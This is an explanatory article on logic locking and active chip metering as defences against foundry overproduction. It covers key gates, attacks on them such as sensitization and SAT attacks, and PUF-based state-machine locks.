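# Logic locking and chip activation as defences against foundry overproduction

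## Why a foundry can make extra chips, and what a lock is meant to prevent

Logic locking is a way of designing a computer chip so that it computes correctly only after someone enters a secret key. Its main purpose is to let the company that designed a chip control how many working copies exist, even when another company makes them. Most chip companies today are "fabless", meaning they own designs but no factory, and they order their chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. *Keynote* (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019), a survey of locking research, counted about 1,350 fabless companies, including Qualcomm and Broadcom, and gave TSMC and Samsung as examples of foundries. Companies divide the work this way because factories are expensive. A modern factory already cost more than $3 billion when Koushanfar wrote *Hardware Metering*, a survey of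 methods for keeping count of manufactured chips, and large firms such as Texas Instruments and AMD were by then handing their newest production to foundries.

A foundry that makes chips for a designer can also make more than the designer ordered and sell the surplus. Engineers call this overproduction, or overbuilding. Logic locking and remote activation are meant to make those surplus chips useless.

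### From design to sale

A chip begins as a description of what it should compute. Software turns that description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A logic gate is a tiny circuit that takes in one or more bits and outputs a single bit; an AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. More software then assigns each gate a place on the silicon and draws the wires, producing a layout file that the designer sends to the foundry. The file contains shapes with no explanation of what they are for, but according to Chakraborty and colleagues, an attacker inside the foundry can extract the netlist from it. To get the same information, an outsider has to buy a chip, strip away its layers one at a time and photograph each of them.

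The layout is used to make masks, patterned plates through which the foundry prints the chip one layer at a time. A full mask set contains the whole physical design. The foundry uses it to print many copies of the chip side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then reuses the same masks on the next wafer.

Some copies come out defective, so the foundry or a separate test company tests each one. A machine feeds the chip inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, using data that the designer provides. The good chips then go into packages with electrical contacts, often at another company, and from there to the designer or its customers.

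Once the masks are ready, the foundry has what it needs to make working copies of the chip. If it also runs the tests, it can sort good surplus chips from bad ones as it does the ordered ones. It can then package the chips itself or pay another company to do it. If the chip is unlocked, none of these later steps requires anything from the designer. Koushanfar describes the relationship as asymmetric because the foundry sees the entire design, while the designer cannot see how many chips are produced or the details of the process, and cannot easily tell whether the foundry changed the layout.

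### What an extra wafer costs

The designer pays for the design work and the masks, and those costs do not recur. Write *M* for the price of the mask set, *w* for the cost of processing one wafer, *g* for the number of good chips on it and *N* for the number of wafers the designer orders. Leaving aside design work, testing and packaging, each ordered chip costs the designer

(*M* + *Nw*) / (*Ng*),

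while each chip on an extra wafer costs the foundry only *w*/*g*. With invented round numbers, a $10 million mask set, $10,000 per wafer, 200 good chips per wafer and an order of 1,000 wafers, the ordered chip costs $100 and the surplus chip $50. The gap widens for short production runs, where fewer chips share the price of the masks, and it widens again once the designer's engineering costs enter the sum. A foundry selling surplus can undercut the legitimate seller and still make money.

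This calculation slightly overstates the foundry's gain. A surplus wafer uses machine time that the foundry could have sold to a legitimate customer, and black-market chips may sell for less than the official price. Still, the foundry does not have to pay to prepare for manufacture, the expense that normally protects a chip design from copying.

### Telling identical chips apart

All chips made from one mask set carry the same pattern, so the designer cannot put a different secret in each chip's pattern without paying for new masks. This makes it hard to control the chips individually.

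A fuse is a small link on the chip that equipment can burn through once to record a bit permanently after manufacture. A row of fuses can hold a serial number. But as Koushanfar points out, a foundry can burn the same number into two chips, so fuses alone cannot expose the foundry's surplus.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a number from random manufacturing variation, which the foundry does not control. One early version used an array of transistors with the same design. Tiny accidental differences between them produced different currents, which the circuit converted into a string of bits that differed from chip to chip. A PUF's output can vary slightly between readings, so the chip also needs an error-correcting code to recover a stable number. Alternatively, the chip can use a random number generator to produce a number when it first receives power, then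 store it.

In passive metering, the designer keeps a register of every chip's identifier and can check chips found on the market against it. An unregistered identifier reveals a surplus chip, but only if somebody finds the chip and reads the identifier. Until then, the chip works normally. Active metering prevents each chip from working until the designer authorises it. Logic locking can supply the mechanism, because a locked circuit gives wrong results until it has its key.

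Logic locking involves two kinds of key. Researchers have named them inconsistently, so *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) proposed a common vocabulary. The internal key is the one the locked circuit uses, and in most schemes it is the same for every copy because every copy has the same circuit. The chip key is the code entered from outside the chip. In the simplest schemes the two keys are identical, so a single leak unlocks every chip of that design. A safer chip computes the internal key from its chip key and its own random number.

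A four-bit example, based on a 2012 proposal that Engels and colleagues describe, shows how one chip's key can fail on another. Suppose the internal key is 1011 and each chip combines its chip key with its PUF output by XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ. A chip whose PUF output is 0110 needs the chip key 1101. If the foundry enters 1101 into a surplus chip whose PUF output is 0011, that chip computes 1110 instead of 1011 and stays locked, because the key it needs is 1000.

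The last basic tool is the public-key signature. The designer keeps a private key, which is needed to sign a message, and releases a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The designer can therefore build the public key into the chip, where the foundry can read it, without letting the foundry forge an approval. EPIC, a scheme first published in 2008, uses signatures this way to let a designer activate chips remotely.

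### Overproduction and its neighbours

Papers on locking tend to open with a list of threats, and the list mixes crimes that call for different defences.

| Threat | What the offender does | What a lock can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Overproduction | The foundry prints surplus chips from the designer's masks | Surplus chips do not work without a key; this is the central aim |
| Design theft | Someone extracts the design, or parts of it, to study or reuse | Some schemes claim to conceal part of the function |
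| Cloning | Another manufacturer copies the chip with masks of its own | The clone inherits the lock unless the cloner removes it first |
| Hidden malicious circuits ("hardware Trojans") | Someone adds a circuit that leaks data or causes failures | Some schemes claim to make this harder |
| Recycling and re-marking | A trader sells used or lower-grade chips as new or better ones | Usually nothing, since a used chip already holds its key |

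Chakraborty and colleagues make the broadest claim for locking, which is that it alone among the five defences they compare protects against every untrusted party, from the supplier of design components to the end user. In their comparison, neither passive metering nor watermarking protects against the foundry. Watermarking hides the designer's signature in the design. The signature is the same in every chip from a mask set, so it proves who owns the design but cannot distinguish an extra chip from one the designer ordered.

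Engels and colleagues are more cautious. They treat overproduction as the primary target, and protection against design theft or malicious circuits as a further claim that only some schemes make. CLIP, one of the schemes they examine, protects only against overproduction. Their narrower reading is more useful for judging a lock, because overproduction and design theft are separate problems in practice. A foundry can sell surplus chips without understanding the circuit, and having unlocked chips does little to help a thief learn how it works.

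### How often does it happen?

Public evidence that foundries overproduce is thin. Locking researchers often cite two American inquiries as motivation, but these are mostly about something other than overproduction. Plaza and Markov, for example, cite both in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, which aims to counteract unauthorized manufacturing.

The larger one, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), surveyed 387 companies and military organizations about counterfeit electronics. Thirty-nine percent had encountered counterfeits between 2005 and 2008, and the number of incidents per year rose from 3,868 to 9,356. The definition was deliberately broad and included unauthorized copies, parts from unauthorized contractors, defective parts, used parts sold as new and genuine parts with false markings. Makers of microcircuits,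 the category that includes processors and memory, most often reported used chips re-marked as new chips of a higher grade. Working copies of original designs, the category that would best fit surplus chips, were among the types they reported least often.

The survey also asked component makers how they had uncovered counterfeits. One possible answer, "Unauthorized Overrun by Contract Manufacturers", ranked last for 2008, below a government reporting programme that had produced no notifications, so its count was zero. Even a positive count would have been hard to interpret, because the department lists contract manufacturers among the customers of component makers. The term probably covers companies that assemble circuit boards, and need not include foundries.

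The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012) records the 8 November 2011 hearing on the second inquiry. Committee staff had collected about 1,800 suspected cases, covering around a million parts, from defence contractors and testing companies. They traced roughly 100 of these cases through the supply chain, and more than 70 percent of those led to China. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, said much of the material came from discarded electronics, which workers took apart by hand before washing the chips, sanding off the markings and printing new ones. Thomas Sharpe, a parts distributor, testified that he had seen this done in the city of Shantou in 2008.

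The individual cases fit that account. In one, a part fell out of its socket in the ice detection module of a Navy P-8A aircraft. It was a counterfeit of a device from Xilinx, which has no factories of its own and so is the kind of company that overproduction threatens. But investigators found that the part and dozens like it were used chips that someone had made to look new. The hearing record also mentions the prosecution of a manager at VisionTech Components, a reseller that had sold counterfeit parts imported from China to more than 1,000 buyers. Levin quoted an industry estimate that counterfeiting cost American chip makers $7.5 billion a year, but that figure covers all counterfeiting, with no separate amount for overproduction.

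Locking the original chips would not have changed any of this. A locked chip normally keeps its internal key in permanent memory after activation, so a chip from a scrapped computer would still work when a trader resold it.

However, the figures do not prove that foundries refrain from making extra chips. Companies in the U.S. Department of Commerce survey mostly discovered counterfeits because the parts were defective, performed badly or looked wrong. A surplus chip made with the original masks and process, and put through the same tests, need not show any of these signs, so the methods that caught recyclers would have missed a careful foundry. The data are also old. The case for concern therefore rests on foundries' opportunity to overproduce, and Engels and colleagues admit that researchers have little insight into what companies know about piracy or what protection they want.

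### Who would take the risk

Engels and colleagues concede that major foundries depend on their customers' trust and seem unlikely to risk their reputation and contracts by secretly selling a customer's chips. But they point out that many smaller foundries take on low-volume work and prototypes, and they see more than a decade of active research as a sign that protection is welcome.

The second point is weak, since researchers can study a threat for years even if it is uncommon. Interest from people with chips to protect is somewhat stronger evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues report that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on locking against an untrusted foundry. The point about smaller foundries is sound, but it applies only to the less advanced chips that they can make. The objection still mostly holds for chips that only the largest foundries can produce, including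 the most advanced AI chips. However, reputation restrains a company better than it restrains the people who work there. Plaza and Markov note that the designer suffers the same damage whether a foundry's management condones the piracy or the offence takes place at a different facility.

### What a lock has to achieve

A foundry weighing up overproduction faces a business decision, and a simple inequality captures it. Let *n* be the number of surplus chips, *p* the price of each and *c* the cost of making, testing and packaging it. Let *a* be the cost of unlocking one chip, *F* the one-off cost of defeating the lock and *L* the expected loss from getting caught. Overproduction pays if

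*n*(*p* − *c* − *a*) > *F* + *L*.

Without a lock, *a* and *F* are zero and only *L* deters the foundry. If one key opens every chip, the lock raises *F* but leaves *a* close to zero. Suppose a surplus chip brings in $20 more than it costs to make. With 100,000 chips to sell, the foundry can spend up to $2 million, less *L*, on finding the key before it loses money. If each chip instead takes $25 of separate work to unlock, the foundry loses money however many it sells. Plaza and Markov make the same point about EPIC, whose designers aimed to make physical tampering unprofitable. They argue that margins in the chip business are low, so even a modest extra cost per chip can defeat mass production. On an expensive chip, the margin is larger and the foundry can spend more on unlocking each one.

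A lock therefore succeeds against overproduction if the foundry cannot sell the surplus chips, and the difficulty of guessing the key is only part of that. Engels and colleagues criticize published work for counting an attack as successful once it recovers the internal key, even against EPIC, where the foundry would still need a valid chip key for each surplus chip. The opposite error, assuming that a lock works because its key is hard to guess, is more dangerous for the designer. A key too long to guess does not help if the foundry can alter a mask so that the circuit no longer depends on the key, or if a chip with the wrong key makes so few mistakes that a buyer will take it anyway.

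## How key gates lock a circuit

A designer can make a circuit depend on a key by adding a few gates to its netlist. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed such a lock in *EPIC* (2008) as part of their scheme for activating chips. Engineers call it combinational locking because it applies to combinational logic, the parts of a chip whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. Older papers call it "logic encryption", but *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) points out that the lock doesn't encrypt anything.

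### Hiding a key bit in a gate

The designer can cut any wire in the circuit and insert an XOR gate that combines the wire's bit, *w*, with a key bit, *k*. The rest of the circuit then receives *w* XOR *k* instead of *w*. The gate passes *w* unchanged when *k* is 0 and inverts it when *k* is 1. An XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, does the reverse, passing *w* when *k* is 1 and inverting it when *k* is 0. Both are key gates, and 128 of them give the circuit a 128-bit key. The key bits come from an on-chip memory that holds no key until activation.

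On their own, these gates reveal the key, because anyone with the netlist can see that each XOR gate needs a 0 and each XNOR gate needs a 1. Designers prevent this by adding inverters and letting the design software merge them into the surrounding logic. Suppose the wire carries *a* AND *b*, and the designer wants an XOR key gate whose correct bit is 1. That gate inverts the signal, so the designer puts an inverter in front of it to compensate. The software combines the AND gate and the inverter into a NAND gate, a common gate in any design. The foundry sees a NAND gate followed by an XOR gate. The original could have been an AND gate, in which case the key bit is 1, or a NAND gate, in which case it is 0.

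The disguise is imperfect because design software merges gates in regular patterns that an attacker can learn. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two attacks that need only the locked netlist. The first runs the locked netlist through design software again with different key guesses and keeps the guess whose result looks most like the locked netlist. It recovered about 65 percent of the key bits on randomly placed key gates, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The second, SAIL, trains a neural network on netlists from before and after the software has processed them. It recovered up to 94 percent of the bits where the software had changed only one level of gates around the key gate, but about 49 percent where the changes reached three levels deep.

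### One circuit and four keys

On input *x*, the original circuit outputs *C*(*x*), and the locked circuit with key *k* outputs *C*′(*x*, *k*). Exactly one key *k* should make *C*′(*x*, *k*) = *C*(*x*) for every *x*. Careless placement of key gates can break this condition. If the designer puts two XOR key gates in a row on a wire whose original value is *w*, the wire then carries *w* XOR *k*₁ XOR *k*₂. The keys 00 and 11 both work, so the two key bits protect the circuit no better than one would.

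A circuit with three inputs is small enough to work out in full. The original computes

*f* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*.

The designer puts an XOR key gate after the AND gate and an XNOR key gate on the output, which gives

*g* = (((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR *c*) XNOR *k*₂.

The correct key is *k*₁ = 0, *k*₂ = 1, because both gates then pass their signals unchanged. The table gives the locked circuit's output for every input and every key (*k*₁, *k*₂), with wrong outputs in bold.

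| *a b c* | *f* | Key (0,1) | Key (1,1) | Key (0,0) | Key (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| Wrong outputs | | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

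The bottom row gives the output corruption of each key, which is the share of inputs on which a chip with that key gives wrong outputs. With key (1,1), the first key gate inverts its signal, but the error reaches the output only when *c* is 0, because the OR gate always outputs 1 when *c* is 1. With key (1,0), both key gates invert, and the second inversion cancels the first when *c* is 0. Key (0,0) has the highest corruption but is the easiest to repair, because its output is always the opposite of the correct one and a single inverter outside the chip fixes it.

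This lock meets the uniqueness condition, but the condition is weak. It requires only that each wrong key produce a wrong output for at least one input, so a lock whose wrong keys did so for only one input in a billion would also meet it.

### How long the key really is

An attacker who tries the values of a 128-bit key in random order needs about 2¹²⁷ tries on average if all 128 bits have to be right at once. But if 64 of the key gates affect only one output of the chip and the other 64 affect only another, the attacker can test each half of the key against its own output. Each half takes 2⁶³ tries on average, so the whole key takes 2⁶⁴. The effective key length, which is the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of tries, falls from 127 bits to 64. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (2018) describes an attack that looks for such divisions by examining the logic cone of each output, meaning all the gates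 that feed it, and searches the key one part at a time.

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov recommended keys of at least 64 bits. If one machine could test a billion keys per second, it would take about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴, but a million such machines would need only about five hours.

An attacker can also learn more from each try than whether the key is correct. In the hill-climbing attack, which Chakraborty and colleagues also describe, he simulates the locked netlist and compares its outputs with the designer's test data. He starts from a guessed key, flips one bit, and keeps the change if it brings the outputs closer to the expected ones. In the worked circuit, he reaches the correct key from (1,1) in one flip. From (0,0) he reaches it only if he flips *k*₂ first. Flipping *k*₁ first takes him to (1,0), which halves the number of errors, but neither flip from there reduces them further,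 so he has to start again from another guess. A foundry that runs the tests already has the test data and does not need an activated chip. The designer can prevent this leak by preparing tests for the chip in its locked state.

Nominal key length is an even poorer guide to how well a lock resists more sophisticated attacks. In an example from *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting SAT Attack for Logic Locking* (2022), the SAT attack (explained in a later section) broke a 192-bit lock on a standard test circuit in under a second.

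### Placing key gates where they do damage

The original scheme put key gates where they would slow the circuit least, which for security amounts to placing them at random, as Pearce (2026) explains in a university lecture. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014), Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran looked for better positions. They noticed that a wrong key bit behaves like a manufacturing defect. Test engineers model many defects as a wire stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, and already had software that finds which inputs carry the effect of such a fault to an output.

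Their method gives every wire a score. For a stuck-at-0 fault on the wire, let *P*₀ be the number of test inputs that expose the fault and *O*₀ the total number of output bits that it changes over those inputs. Define *P*₁ and *O*₁ in the same way for a stuck-at-1 fault. Then

fault impact = *P*₀*O*₀ + *P*₁*O*₁.

In the worked circuit, a stuck-at-0 fault on the wire leaving the AND gate changes the output for one of the eight input combinations (*a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0), and a stuck-at-1 fault changes it for three. There is only one output bit, so the wire's score is 1×1 + 3×3 = 10. The output wire scores 5×5 + 3×3 = 34, the wire from input *c* scores 18 and the wire from input *a* scores 2. The method puts a key gate on the wire with the highest score, sets that gate to a random wrong bit and recomputes the scores. Recomputing accounts for key gates that cancel each other, as the two gates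 do under key (1,0).

The researchers wanted a wrong key to corrupt half of a chip's output bits, because that makes the outputs hardest for an attacker to repair. An attacker who knows that *Q* of the *N* output bits are wrong, but not which ones, faces "*N* choose *Q*" possibilities. For four outputs, that number is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 as *Q* goes from 0 to 4, so it is highest when half the bits are wrong. This is a good argument against repair, but preventing overproduction depends on whether a buyer would accept the chip. The same report gives a better test in its example of a processor that fails on only two or three instructions. The attacker can still use it by recompiling his programs to avoid those instructions.

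The researchers compared the two kinds of placement on standard test circuits and on control units from OpenSPARC T1, a processor with a published design. They allowed up to 128 key gates and applied 1,000 random inputs. The table shows the share of output bits that a random wrong key corrupted, at the setting that came closest to corrupting half of them, and the number of key gates used at that setting.

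| Circuit | XOR/XNOR gates, random positions | XOR/XNOR gates, positions chosen by fault impact |
|---|---|---|
| C432 | 50% with 110 gates | 50% with 16 gates |
| S838 | 55% with 28 gates | 50% with 2 gates |
| S9234 | 14% with 118 gates | 50% with 39 gates |
| OpenSPARC thread switch | 12% with 126 gates | 38% with 125 gates |

Key gates in chosen positions clearly corrupt more output bits per gate than randomly placed ones, and the gap is widest on circuits where the effects of random gates mostly fail to reach the outputs. But output corruption is a poor measure of overall security. In S838, two key gates are enough to corrupt half of the output bits, yet an attacker has only four keys to try. The figures also describe random wrong keys, while a foundry looking for chips to sell would search for the wrong key that does the least harm. That key may corrupt far fewer bits than average.

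Key gates take up area, use power and slow the circuit. *EPIC* described its effect on delay and power as negligible. The Air Force Research Laboratory study found that the overhead depends on circuit size. With chosen positions for the key gates, it stayed below 5 percent for circuits of more than about 3,000 gates, but it was very high for circuits of fewer than 2,000, where even 30 extra gates are a noticeable addition. On a full processor, the designer can limit locking to the control units, which occupy about 1 percent of the chip. Researchers still use the approach. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) ranks wires by fault analysis to decide where its key gates go.

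### Multiplexers and look-up tables

A multiplexer is a switch that passes the signal from one of two input wires, depending on a third wire, the control. To use one as a key gate, the designer connects the original wire to one input, a different wire from the circuit to the second input, and the key bit to the control. The wrong key bit selects the wrong wire. Since the original wire can go to either input, the correct bit can be 0 or 1 without any inverters to disguise it. XOR locks are secure only if nobody can infer the key bit from the type of gate, and *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) presents a multiplexer scheme called D-MUX as an answer to this weakness.

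The drawback is that multiplexers corrupt the output less. An XOR gate with the wrong key bit always inverts its signal, but a multiplexer with the wrong bit has no effect when its two input wires carry the same value. If the first key gate in the worked circuit is replaced with a multiplexer that selects between *a* AND *b* and the wire *c*, and the second key gate is removed, the wrong bit makes the circuit compute *c* OR *c*, which is *c*. This differs from *f* on one input out of eight, compared with four for the XOR gate in the same place. To limit the loss, the fault-impact method picks a second wire that is likely to differ from the first. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two wires carry a 1, it favours pairs for which *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) is high. It also rejects any wire that would create a loop in the circuit, because loops are rare in ordinary logic and would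 reveal to the attacker which input is false. Even so, on S9234, 92 multiplexers corrupted 43 percent of the output bits, while 39 XOR and XNOR gates corrupted half.

Designers can also replace a gate with a look-up table, a small memory that stores the output for each combination of inputs. A table with two inputs has four entries, and it acts as an AND gate if they hold 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the entries are key bits, the foundry sees a block that could compute any of 16 functions, whereas an XOR key gate leaves only two possibilities, the original signal or its inverse.

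A large lookup table makes a much stronger lock, because each query to a working chip reveals only one entry. But tables grow quickly, with 2ᵐ entries for *m* inputs. In *Circuit Obfuscation and Oracle-guided Attacks* (2017), Shamsi, Li and colleagues cite estimates that fully programmable logic takes on average 30 times the area of fixed logic, three to four times the delay and 10 times the power. Designers therefore use small tables, but these can be broken. When the researchers replaced 32 gates of C432 with six-input tables, which store 2,048 bits in total, the SAT attack needed 257 queries and under three seconds.

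### Reading the key one bit at a time

Early papers argued that finding the key was computationally hard because the attacker had to solve *C*′(*x*, *k*) = *C*(*x*) for *k*. Shamsi and colleagues object that this is the wrong problem, since the attacker does not have a formula for *C*. But the attacker may have an activated chip bought on the market, which is more useful than a formula. Researchers call such a chip an oracle if the attacker can feed it inputs and read its outputs.

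In 2012 Rajendran and colleagues described the sensitization attack, in which an attacker looks for an input that makes a single key bit visible at an output. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) demonstrates the attack on the same small circuit with only the first key gate in place. Setting *a* to 0 makes the AND gate output 0, so the key gate outputs *k*₁. Setting *c* to 0 lets that value through the OR gate, so the chip outputs the key bit.

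With both key gates in place, the attack takes two queries. The attacker first sets *c* to 1. The OR gate then outputs 1 regardless of *k*₁, so the chip outputs 1 XNOR *k*₂, which equals *k*₂. He reads a 1, so *k*₂ is 1. Next he sets all three inputs to 0. The OR gate now passes *k*₁, and the last gate leaves it unchanged because *k*₂ is 1. He reads a 0, so the full key is *k*₁ = 0 and *k*₂ = 1.

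The attacker finds the inputs by analysing the netlist and gets the answers from the oracle. According to *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019), the attack time grows in proportion to the number of key bits. If every bit of a 128-bit key is exposed in this way, the attacker needs 128 queries instead of 2¹²⁷ tries, and the effective key length falls to 7 bits.

The attacker needs access to the locked logic itself. In a real chip, most combinational logic sits between flip-flops (one-bit memories inside the chip) rather than between the external pins. Test engineers reach the flip-flops through a scan chain, extra wiring that lets them load and read the stored bits. The Air Force Research Laboratory report argues that a purchased chip is of little help to an attacker because the designer disables this access after testing. This protection is useful, but it comes from disabling the test port rather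 than from the lock, so the key gates are as exposed as before if the attacker restores access.

The answer that Rajendran's group proposed was to place key gates so that they interfere with one another, a strategy called strong logic locking. In the worked circuit the attacker could silence *k*₁ by setting *c* to 1, an input he controls. Now take a circuit that computes *a* AND *b*, and put an XOR key gate on each input:

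*h* = (*a* XOR *k*₁) AND (*b* XOR *k*₂).

To see *k*₁ at the output, the attacker has to make the other input of the AND gate 1, which means setting *b* to the opposite of *k*₂, a bit he does not know. He cannot see *k*₂ on its own for the same reason. *AFIA* (2022) calls key gates like these non-mutable. The attacker has to work on both bits together, and if *n* such wires meet in one AND gate, he may need as many as 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Strong logic locking searches for positions where every key gate in a large group interferes with every other.

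Interference between key gates can also reduce how often a wrong key corrupts the output. In the same example, an AND gate with *n* inputs outputs 1 on exactly one input pattern. A wrong key only changes which pattern that is, so the output is wrong on just two of the 2ⁿ patterns. With 20 key gates that is about two in a million, and a buyer might never notice. Real strong-locking schemes spread their gates over more varied logic and corrupt the output more often than this extreme case, but they still face a trade-off between interference and corruption. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* mentions a later iterative method by Karmakar and colleagues that tries to choose positions that block sensitization while keeping output corruption high.

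## Locking each chip in its own starting state

Key gates alone give every copy of a chip the same key. In 2007, Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed a lock that starts each chip in a different state, so each needs a different key, in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*. They presented it as the first active metering scheme. The lock works on the chip's control logic, which decides what the chip does next.

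### States that only the designer can navigate

Engineers describe control logic as a finite state machine, a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states in response to inputs. A washing machine's controller, for instance, moves from "filling" to "washing" when a sensor detects that the drum is full. Formally, the machine has sets of states, inputs and outputs, along with two functions. The transition function δ(*q*, *a*) gives the next state when the machine is in state *q* and receives input *a*, and the output function λ(*q*, *a*) gives the signals it sends to the rest of the chip. Normal operation begins in the reset state, *q*₀.

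Flip-flops store the current state as a pattern of bits. *k* flip-flops can store 2ᵏ patterns, so a machine with five states needs three flip-flops and leaves three of the eight patterns unused. Alkabani and Koushanfar's method adds flip-flops until the unused patterns vastly outnumber the original states, then turns those patterns into extra states with transitions of their own. In their small example, a five-state machine grows to 32 states with five flip-flops, and the chip does useful work only in the original five states.

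When the power comes on, a PUF loads the flip-flops with bits that depend on that chip's manufacturing variation. The chip almost certainly wakes up in one of the added states and stays useless until someone feeds it inputs that lead to *q*₀. Suppose the machine reads two bits at a time and the designer's transition table contains these invented entries:

- from state 22, input 01 leads to state 9;
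- from state 9, input 11 leads to state 17;
- from state 17, input 00 leads to *q*₀.

A chip that powers up in state 22 needs the sequence 01, 11, 00 as its chip key. The foundry reads the starting state through the scan chain and sends it to the designer, who traces a path through the table and sends back the key. The foundry stores the key in permanent memory on the chip, and the chip replays it at every power-up. The foundry has the netlist but not the table, and the scheme's security depends on the claim that nobody can feasibly work out the table from the netlist.

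The designer learns how many keys the foundry requests, but not exactly how many chips work. The foundry runs the normal tests after unlocking, so the designer also has to issue keys for defective chips. If 85 percent of chips work but the foundry reports 80 percent, it can request 125,000 keys for an order of 100,000 and keep the 6,250 extra working chips.

### The odds of a lucky start

If all patterns are equally likely and *m* of them are original states, a chip starts in an original state with probability *m*/2ᵏ. Alkabani and Koushanfar illustrate this with 100 original states and 30 state bits, which gives 100/2³⁰, or about one in 10.7 million. If a foundry made 100,000 surplus chips, the expected number that would work by accident is about 0.01.

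A bigger risk is that a surplus chip starts in the same state as a chip the designer has already activated, because the foundry can then reuse the key. With 100,000 activated chips and 100,000 surplus ones, the foundry should expect about nine matches at 30 bits, too few to be worth selling, and about 9,100 at 20 bits. These counts leave out surplus chips that start in a state an activated chip passes through on its way to *q*₀. In the example above, the foundry can use the key for state 22 to work out how to unlock chips that start in states 9 and 17. Both problems almost disappear with the 100 or more added flip-flops that Alkabani and Koushanfar expect in an industrial design.

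### Black holes

A black hole is a state, or a small group of states, that the machine cannot leave whatever input it receives. The designer can add transitions from the working states into a black hole and use them to disable a chip remotely, for example after unusual activity on a network. Extra circuitry can keep the machine in the black hole after a restart. A "gray hole" has a single exit, which requires a long input sequence known to the designer. The paper does not include a design for the channel that would carry the disabling command, and a chip that never connects to a network would not receive one.

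Black holes also make it harder to unlock a chip by guessing. In simulations with a limit of one million guesses, random inputs unlocked a machine with 12 added flip-flops after about 80,000 guesses on average, and one with 15 after about 590,000. Adding one black hole to the 12-flip-flop machine raised the average to the limit or just below it.

### Checking the chip while it runs

Once a chip reaches *q*₀, the lock no longer checks anything. *Remote Activation of ICs for Piracy Prevention and Digital Right Management*, published the same year by Alkabani, Koushanfar and Potkonjak, describes a variant that keeps checking during normal operation. This variant copies a few of the original states instead of adding many new ones.

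In their example, the state S2 has four copies between S1 and S3. On reaching S1, the chip sends a stored input to its PUF, which returns 0011. The first two bits, 00, select the copy that leads to S3 only if the next value is 01. The chip computes that value by XORing the other two bits, 11, with its key, so the key has to be 10. On a chip whose PUF returns 0001, the same key gives 11 and the machine gets stuck. That chip needs the key 00. A real design would use longer keys and more copies.

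The added transitions need a lot of logic. Across ten standard test controllers, six extra states increased the controllers' area by an average of 138 percent when the researchers chose the states to copy at random, and by 78 percent when they chose those with the fewest outgoing transitions. The percentage increase for a full chip is much smaller, because the control logic is such a small part of it.

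### Attacks that the inventors foresaw

Alkabani and Koushanfar list nine attacks and assume a strong attacker who has the netlist and can observe every signal in the chip. The table gives the most important attacks.

| Attack | What the foundry does | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Feeds in random inputs until the chip reaches *q*₀ or a state seen on an activated chip | Many added states, and black holes |
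| Reverse engineering | Recovers the transition table and separates the added states from the original ones | Merge the machine with the chip's test and debugging machines |
| Replaying a starting state | Forces a locked chip into the starting state of an activated one and reuses its key | Make the structure of the machine depend on the PUF as well |
| Replaying the reset state | Reads *q*₀ from an activated chip and forces locked chips into it | Give groups of chips different reset states, selected by the PUF |
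| Replacing the controller | Records the control signals and builds a new machine that produces them | Merge the machine with others, which makes this harder |
| Selective reporting | Requests keys only for chips with similar starting states, hoping that one will fit an unreported chip | Estimate the variation between chips and stop issuing keys if it is suspiciously small |

They tested only the brute-force attack numerically. The other answers are design proposals, and the most important concerns the reset state. In the basic scheme *q*₀ is the same in every copy, so it acts as an internal key. A foundry that can start its chips in *q*₀ needs no chip keys. PUF-dependent reset states would block a simple replay, but an attacker who can read the machine's structure could look for all the reset states.

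### The cost, and a proof

Fifteen added flip-flops took up roughly the same area whatever the size of the circuit, so they more than doubled the area of a small test circuit but added less than 1 percent to the largest. Delay did not change on any circuit except the very smallest. All these figures come from design software, because the researchers were quoted $500,000 to manufacture one circuit.

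Koushanfar (2012), in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance*, tried to prove the security claim. Her proof starts from a password check, a program that does something only for one secret input. A programmer can hide the password by storing only its hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who reads the program can then test guesses but learns nothing more. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai had shown in 2004 that programs with several passwords, each releasing its own output, can hide those passwords in a similar way. Koushanfar treats each added state as such a program. The passwords are the inputs that lead out of the state, and the correct one releases the next state. The route to *q*₀ stays hidden if the passwords of every state do.

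The result depends on several assumptions:

- The hash behaves like a "random oracle", an ideal function that answers each new input with a random value.
- The design software turns the state machine into gates without exposing the passwords.
- The foundry has the netlist and layout but no description of the state machine.
- A significant change to the design would cost the foundry as much as designing a new chip.
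- The PUF gives reasonably stable answers and is hard to remove.

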